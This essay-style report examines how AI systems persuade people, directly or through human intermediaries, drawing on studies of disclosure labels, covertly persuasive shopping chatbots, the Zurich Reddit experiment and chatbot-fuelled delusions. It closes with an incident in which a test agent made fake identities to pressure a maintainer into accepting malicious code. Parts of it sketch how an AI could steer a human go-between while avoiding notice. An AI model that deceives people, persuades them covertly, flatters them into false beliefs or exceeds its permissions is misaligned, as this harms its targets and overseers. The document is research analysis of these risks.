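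One contrary result is harder to explain this way. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. But Gallegos and colleagues cite a similar study, by Boissin and colleagues, in which believing the partner was an AI made no significant difference. It is therefore uncertain whether people are less persuaded in conversation when they think their partner is an AI, and the effect may depend on the subject.

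Labels seem to matter more for pictures. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labelling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This may be because a photograph is evidence only if it is real, whereas a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. If the councillor's colleagues learned that her picture of the site under water was AI-generated, it would be worthless as evidence, but they might still accept her argument about drainage.

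Recognising that an AI wrote something doesn't help people tell whether it is true, and could mislead them. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which Lin and Zhang showed people accurate and misleading posts about science, some with a red notice that an AI had generated them. The notice made people find the accurate posts less credible and the misleading ones more credible. Targets in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also couldn't reliably tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a coworker who wants to catch a false figure will probably have to look it up.

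### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade

People respond much more strongly to learning what an AI is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Participants were randomly assigned to see no disclosure, an "AI generated" label, or the same label with the chatbot's instructions. The label appeared on a card before the chat and in a banner during it. In the third group, the card also quoted the instructions, which included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method of persuading with facts, and an order to hide its goal.

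Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label gave people little new information, because at least 98% of people in every group said they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier.

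The study had no control conversation on an unrelated subject, so part of each rise may have happened without persuasion. If attitudes would have risen by 2 points anyway, reading the instructions cut the persuasive effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60% instead of half. The researchers also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive, and they can't tell which part of the disclosure reduced the effect.

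However, all three groups knew that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy. It could evidently have a large effect while openly advocating, and reading about the method and the concealment reduced that effect. The councillor's colleagues already know she wants their votes. If the same pattern holds for her, a reporter obtaining the AI's instructions is a bigger risk to her than seeming keen.

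A short warning can also be enough if it says whose side the AI is on. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

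The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and a milder one reduced it by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% without a warning to 22% with the strongest one. Both warnings also reduced persuasion compared with a notice that ChatGPT had biases in no particular direction. This suggests that people were reacting to an opponent's influence and not just to an imperfect source.

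People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought that people might stop paying attention to an AI they believed was biased. In the British experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions also stayed in the conversation slightly longer. A suspicious colleague may therefore ask the councillor harder questions instead of avoiding her, which would make live help from the AI more useful to her than advice given beforehand. But both experiments required people to have the conversation, and outside a study they could refuse.

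*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners warning users that a chatbot was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with them and flatter them. The banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to use it again, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. Perhaps people don't know how to act on such a warning, because a chatbot that flatters them may still give good advice. This is a problem for the councillor as well as her targets, since she is the one who talks to the AI every week.

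### Shoppers and sponsored books

The studies of warnings told people what to look for. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, also tested whether people notice persuasion by themselves. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The software had secretly designated a random fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored. The researchers compared five ways of promoting these:

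- **Search placement:** a search page listed sponsored books first, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot's instructions were to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Disclosed persuasion:** the chatbot did the same, but people read a warning beforehand that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
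- **Subtle persuasion:** the chatbot's instructions were to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so.

Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
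|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Disclosed persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so placement alone did little, even in a chat. With active persuasion, people picked sponsored books nearly three times as often as with search placement. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly.

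The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because judging by the standard errors, the true difference could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers ran the disclosed and subtle conditions about two weeks after the other three, so the comparison is less clean than one within a single experiment.

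The detection score for disclosed persuasion seems surprisingly low, given that the labels were on the screen. Some people may not have thought of an openly labelled promotion as bias when they answered the question. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people noticed that a book was sponsored but didn't connect this to how the chatbot talked about it.

People found the subtle chatbot harder to detect, but it was also less persuasive. Active persuasion added 34 points to the rate for chat placement, and the subtle chatbot kept only about 40% of that gain. It personalised its recommendations less and was less likely to dismiss the other books with a flat description. The same trade-off may apply to an AI that tells the councillor to avoid sounding rehearsed.

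Most people failed to detect the persuasion because they never suspected it. In the persuasion condition, only 22% of people reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named. This suggests that most people wouldn't look closely at the councillor's messages, but a reporter or town clerk with a reason to do so might work out what the messages were promoting.

The chatbots also described the other books briefly and flatly, or attached warnings to them. These two habits predicted whether a shopper chose the sponsored book better than praise for that book did, although the researchers didn't vary them at random. They are difficult to notice because a shopper has to think about what the chatbot isn't saying. A councillor who hears only weak objections to the lease may not notice either, and may pass on a one-sided account in good faith.

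After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. The others were apparently still happy with their choice after learning that someone had steered it.

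The shoppers may have been right to react as they did. The software picked sponsored books at random from those that matched a request, so they were as suitable on average as the rest, and a reader lost little by taking one. That may also explain why disclosure had much less effect here than in the British experiment on policies, where people had an opinion to defend. Someone deciding on a land lease has more to lose than a shopper choosing a novel and can also consult other sources, whereas the shoppers had agreed not to look the books up online.

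### Four months on Reddit

In 2024 and 2025, a group at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The test took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who finds a reply convincing can give its writer a "delta" to show that it changed their view.

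According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unpublished summary, the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. For each post they selected, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model also guessed the writer's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The researchers wrote none of the comments but said they checked each one for harmful content.

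Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments.

By the researchers' own account, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments, though people may have had suspicions they didn't post. Other readers approved of the comments on the whole, and their votes earned the accounts more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, which made the AI look more trustworthy.

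Nobody outside the research team is known to have uncovered the experiment before the team disclosed it. Ho (2025) reports that the researchers told the forum's moderators as a planned step in the study. The moderators, who had not agreed to the experiment, informed users in late April 2025. The experiment broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and the moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members without their consent. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication.

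Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people could still trust that they weren't arguing with bots and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose. iAfrica reports that the models' instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

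The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule, but said that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics commission also judged the findings important and the risks minimal, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand but that its decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

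The researchers report in their summary that personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, replies based only on the post 17%, and replies from a model trained on successful past comments 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users. These figures call for caution. No journal has reviewed them, and the researchers randomly assigned posts to kinds of AI reply, but not to human writers. The 3% covers everybody who comments, including people who write one quick sentence, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates. The AI also based some of its arguments on experiences it had invented, which a truthful human couldn't do.

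The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them. If deletions were equally common in each group and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the rate for personalised replies would have been about 8%. That is still above the 3% for ordinary users, but the comparison remains unfair. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, and nobody checked what the writers of the posts believed a month later.

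The experiment is better evidence about detection than about persuasion. The accounts spoke to strangers who had asked to hear the other side and couldn't check the accounts' stories. The councillor can't invent a life story for colleagues who have known her for years, and she will meet them again after the vote.

### What discovery could cost the councillor

The councillor's reputation may suffer if people discover the AI's role, even if they still find her argument persuasive. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who read the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone didn't produce this reaction. The councillor could also lose support for researching the lease with a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strongest warning about bias reduced support by 0.24 standard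 deviations for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy.

Voters may also punish a candidate for disclosing that an advertisement uses AI. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) covers an experiment in which Scott Brennen's team at New York University showed people advertisements for invented candidates. By then, about two dozen American states had regulated political advertisements that use AI and required them to carry a label saying so.

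Openness about using AI can still be the better choice for someone who needs to be trusted later. In Long, Oyewole and colleagues' *The Disclosure Dilemma*, 1,500 people read public health messages. Disclosing at the start that an AI had helped made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but the disclosure protected the credibility of the institution that sent them. If the councillor says at the start that a chatbot helped with her figures, she might lose some influence over this vote but keep her colleagues' trust for the next.

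These findings complicate the simple model of the councillor's campaign, which assumed that discovery removes everything the AI added. In that model, when half of her decisions followed the AI, it added 5 points to her own 10 and had a 36% chance of going unnoticed, so her average gain was 1.8 points. If discovery removes only half of what the AI added, as the disclosure of instructions did, her average gain rises to about 3.4 points. But if she also loses 3 of her own 10 points upon discovery because colleagues trust her less, the gain falls to about 1.5. The loss from reduced trust therefore matters as much as how much of the AI's added influence survives discovery, and the experiments with anonymous campaigns and chatbots can't show how large that loss would be for her.

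### Other people in the room

The councillor's colleagues will also hear from one another. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested how a fellow listener affects persuasion. In the study, 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an AI persuader. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as another listener and raised doubts. Yuu came to agree with the persuader in the third of five exchanges in two of these groups, but never did in the third group.

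People changed their attitudes more when Yuu accepted the argument than when it remained unconvinced, and most of all if they had chatted with it in a friendly way beforehand. The first colleague the councillor wins over could therefore help her persuade the next, while one persistent sceptic might hold several others back, even if the sceptic doesn't know that an AI is involved. However, Yuu was a machine and healthy eating has few opponents, so the effect among rival politicians could be quite different.

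A colleague who switches his vote will also have to explain why to his voters, which might make him examine the councillor's case more carefully. It could also make him more receptive to the case, because an AI can supply plenty of respectable reasons for a vote. In the experiments on policies and books described above, people answered privately, didn't have to defend their answers, and couldn't discuss the conversation with others first. A researcher could test the effects of accountability and discussion by telling half the targets that they will have to justify their answer to a group, and measuring their attitudes again after the group has met.

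The same experiments don't test for a change in the councillor's behaviour, which only people close to her could notice. Their participants met a chatbot or an anonymous account and had no memory of how it used to behave, and the listeners in the speech-shadowing experiments had no such memory of the speaker. In chess, the test for outside help needed hundreds of earlier games to establish how a player normally plays. The councillor's husband and colleagues have a similar record of her behaviour, but only in memory, and nobody has asked them to compare it with anything.

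Familiarity could also help the councillor avoid suspicion. People who know her can think of many ordinary reasons for a change, such as a report she has read or a conversation with a constituent, and may accept one of these before they think of an AI. People who met an echoborg without being warned similarly put its odd replies down to shyness.

A direct test would recruit committees whose members have worked together for some time, and have an AI persuade one member of each to argue for a proposal. At the meeting, some of the persuaded members would repeat the AI's words, some would receive occasional advice from it and some would have no further help. Afterward, the researchers would ask the other members how they voted and whether anything about their colleague had seemed different. They would need to word the second question so that it didn't hint at the answer. They would also need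 to ask it in committees where nobody had used an AI, because people who know each other well sometimes think a colleague is acting strangely when nothing has happened.

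## Recorded cases of people acting on a chatbot's direction

Until somebody runs a test like that, the closest evidence about real intermediaries comes from people who followed a chatbot's directions in their own lives. No researcher set how much control the chatbot had over them. Some sent the chatbot's messages word for word, and one man promised to let a chatbot run a city. Without a comparison group, these cases can't show how much the chatbot added to what the person would have achieved alone. But they often show who chose the goal, how closely the person followed the chatbot, who could object and what happened.

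### Messages sent word for word

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which talking to an AI leads people to hold false beliefs, make judgments that don't reflect their values, or act against those values.

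Their own example is similar to the land lease. Someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressing her to put economic needs above the environment when she doesn't think they should come first. Or, if she is short of time and asks it to write her public comment, it could distort only her action by writing one that doesn't express her position.

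A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. For actions, that potential exists when the user hands over decisions or messages in which values matter. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret.

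| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | About 0.017% | 0.018% |

BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate of severe potential for actions as 1 in 6,000. The rate of actual signs can be higher because it also includes conversations with only moderate potential.

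In this sample, 0.018% is about 270 conversations. In one group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't theirs ("it wasn't me"). Some reported that the recipient had rejected or blocked them, or that an argument had got worse. A model wrote these summaries and used illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations to protect users' privacy, so the quoted words may not be any one person's.

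Some users gave Claude even more control. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote romantic messages for them, emojis included, and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. They sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. These users were in a similar position to the councillor with the earpiece, except that they had chosen the goal and asked for the script. Because the messages were private, a friend who might have objected would usually not have seen them before they were sent.

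The regretted messages show that people can follow an AI closely and still not get the response they wanted from the target. They don't show that AI-written messages usually fail, because people whose messages worked had no reason to regret them. Some of the people who regretted their messages might also have done just as badly in their own words.

There was less regret in another group of about 50 conversations, in which users came to hold false beliefs, such as that intelligence services were watching them. Some then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Someone who still believes would be more useful to an AI that needed a committed intermediary than someone who copies out its messages and feels embarrassed the next day.

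Users' ratings show a similar difference. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those with signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Approval was below average for conversations with signs of distorted actions, although this is partly true by definition, since regret was one of the signs.

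About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that people relied more on a chatbot when they discussed personal matters. Signs of actual distortion were more common among users who treated Claude as an authority or were attached to it.

### What software can learn from transcripts

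The 1.5 million conversations were too many for people to read, so these rates depend on how accurately a model classified them. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

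Small errors matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 30 in every 100,000 conversations truly involve severe distortion and the software finds them all. If it also wrongly flags 50 others, it will report a rate of 0.08% instead of 0.03%, and most of its flags will be false alarms.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* how often automated labels can be wrong. They used a separate model to label 391,562 chat messages, then checked two sensitive categories by hand. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the model agreed with people only slightly more often than chance.

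Software also misses cases, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot, and someone with a false belief may never find out it is false. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low. They may be right, but false alarms raise the rates, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The researchers couldn't answer the main question about intermediaries even with better software, because they examined each conversation separately and couldn't follow a person from one week to the next. They also saw the recipient's reaction only if the user described it. Their first filter removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which probably excluded many people who wanted help manipulating somebody. They suggest that future work examine how users might disempower other people through AI.

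This kind of analysis is more useful for finding patterns and comparing groups. For example, if the software makes similar errors on every topic, the large gap between relationships and software development is probably real. Comparisons over time are harder to interpret. The potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations users rated, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

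### Three weeks with Lawrence

Reporters obtained Allan Brooks's whole chat history and spoke to people around him, so his case shows more than a single conversation could. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a republished New York Times investigation, describes how Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks, he spent about 300 hours talking to the chatbot, which he named Lawrence, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply. It convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics.

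The goal developed during the conversation. Brooks began out of curiosity and later hoped to make money. Then ChatGPT claimed that his theory had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and told him to warn people. It drafted messages to security experts and government agencies, which he sent, and suggested that he call himself an independent security researcher on LinkedIn, which he did. He asked it more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him.

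Brooks was a hard-working intermediary who followed ChatGPT closely, but he persuaded almost none of the targets. One mathematician at an American government agency replied and asked for proof. Brooks had more success when he sent screenshots and casual texts to his friends. His best friend of 20 years thought he might be onto something, and several others got drawn in.

Friendship may be part of the reason his friends took up the idea more readily than the experts who were sent ChatGPT's drafts. But the experts could also judge the mathematics, which his friends couldn't, and they probably receive other strange warnings. His friends lost nothing by getting excited about the theory.

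*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks's colleagues saw his work getting worse, his 13-year-old son found him withdrawn, and his older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT that he was now playing the matter down to his brother. ChatGPT offered to write a simpler version of the story for him and added, "You just need him to see you're still you."

A chatbot with no apparent plan thus helped an intermediary deal with a suspicious relative. An AI that did have a plan could help the councillor in the same way if her husband questioned her. The brother's objection shows that noticing a change in someone isn't enough to stop it. By then, according to Milton, Brooks trusted the chatbot more than he trusted his brother.

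The experts' silence had more effect in the end. ChatGPT told him it showed how serious his findings were, but that explanation satisfied him less as more people failed to answer. He also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, and Milton reports that its first reply encouraged him by saying he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. About a week later, he described the theory more neutrally, and Gemini put the chance that it was true close to zero. He then copied each chatbot's replies to the other for half an hour, until ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything up.

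The New York Times reporters later gave parts of the conversation to Gemini and Claude and asked them to continue it. Both played along much as ChatGPT had. So Gemini seems to have helped Brooks because it hadn't taken part in the story and he had stopped asking leading questions. Rival AIs can protect a decision-maker from a trusted adviser without being any wiser than the adviser, but the person has to consult them separately and describe the situation fairly.

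Clinicians became involved only afterwards, and they disagreed. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July didn't think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had no history of mental illness and doesn't believe cannabis played a part. He is now suing OpenAI, which gives him a stake in how people understand the case.

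### Other delusions

KION reports that a man named James tried to build a home for a conscious AI on a computer in his basement. He copied and pasted commands while the chatbot coached him "every step of the way". It also suggested a harmless way to describe the project, as an Alexa that listens better. He now thinks the chatbot was role-playing without his realising it. The chatbot controlled the technical work almost completely, but the work was not an attempt to persuade anyone.

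Most of the delusions that Moore and colleagues studied may have been similar in this respect. They collected chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, many of them from a support group. In two of the logs, they noted a need to share discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. Another user tried to found a church. These counts come from a short list of themes, so the researchers may not have recorded every attempt to influence others.

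On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it.

Isolation may make such spirals worse, but people who are not isolated can also enter them. Brooks had friends, children and a concerned brother. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude involved people whose other support had collapsed. Most of the rest involved people with at least some support.

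These cases don't show how common chatbot-linked delusions are, because journalists choose striking ones and Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm. We also can't tell which features of the conversations were dangerous without logs from similar heavy users who weren't harmed. Flattery appeared in most of the chatbots' messages, but it might be nearly as common in conversations that do no harm.

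Most of these people used older models, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer chatbots still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. It used conversation histories from 18 users who had experienced such spirals to test how the newer chatbots would reply. The test measures only what a chatbot writes, so it doesn't show whether a user would believe the reply or act on it.

### A candidate who promised to obey

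In 2024, Victor Miller, a library employee, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He had built it on ChatGPT, named it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen, and called himself its "meat avatar". According to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*, VIC would decide whether to sign or veto legislation while Miller attended ceremonies.

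Miller's promise to follow VIC's decisions as mayor would have publicly put him under the chatbot's direct control, but the chatbot hadn't persuaded him to make it. Cowboy State Daily's *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* (2024) reports that Miller created VIC's campaign himself. As VIC's maker, he could also have changed its instructions, and as mayor he could have broken his promise the first time he disliked a decision. His arrangement would have depended on his consent as much as the councillor's does.

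Because Miller was open about the plan, officials and voters could object before he had any power. ABC News' *Political newcomers seek to beat U.S. House, Senate incumbents in Wyoming* reports that Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, doubted that an AI candidate could legally run. The county clerk, Debra Lee, treated Miller, rather than the AI, as the candidate. Laramie County Clerk (2024) explains that only qualified electors can run, and that people didn't generally know Miller as VIC, so the ballot would carry his own name.

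Her decision kept the AI's name off the ballot but did not prevent the arrangement. Voters who liked the idea could still vote for Miller, and no official had to decide whether a mayor may do whatever a chatbot tells him. The law would presumably have treated VIC's decisions as Miller's own, just as a council would count the councillor's vote as hers no matter who persuaded her.

Miller received 327 of the 11,036 votes in the August primary, or about 3%. GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election* reports that he came fourth of six candidates, and only the top two advanced. The result doesn't show how many votes he lost because of the AI. He was a newcomer running against a sitting mayor, and he might have received fewer votes without VIC, which brought him most of his publicity. A survey that described the same candidate with and without the promise to obey a chatbot could isolate the effect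 of that promise.

Miller announced a new organisation, the Rational Governance Alliance, when he conceded, according to StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor*. Ballotpedia's *Victor Miller* lists the 2024 primary as his last election, but the site updates such pages only for campaigns it covers, so he may have run for office since.

Politicians can also use chatbots without announcing it. Sharma and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of language in the House of Commons suggesting that some British MPs use them to write speeches. Voters can't judge an arrangement they don't know about, and unusual word choice is much weaker evidence of an AI's influence than a candidate's own boast.

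### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a person's approval without an intermediary. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where a human maintainer had to approve the code. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

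The agent used deception to pursue the task the researchers had given it, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But the researchers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and mistakes in the set-up sometimes made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of the 122 runs, mostly in one connected series of events. AISI warns that this doesn't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it is unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real.

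The maintainer was a skilled target with a habit of checking. Unlike the Reddit users, who couldn't check the AI accounts' life stories, a maintainer can inspect the code and reject it without knowing who is asking. Similarly, a councillor's colleague could ask for the drainage survey instead of wondering who wrote the councillor's speech.

AISI nevertheless found that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance. The fake identities were also a poor substitute for someone the maintainer knew. A longtime contributor might have got the same code approved more easily, but the agent would first have had to persuade that person to submit it.
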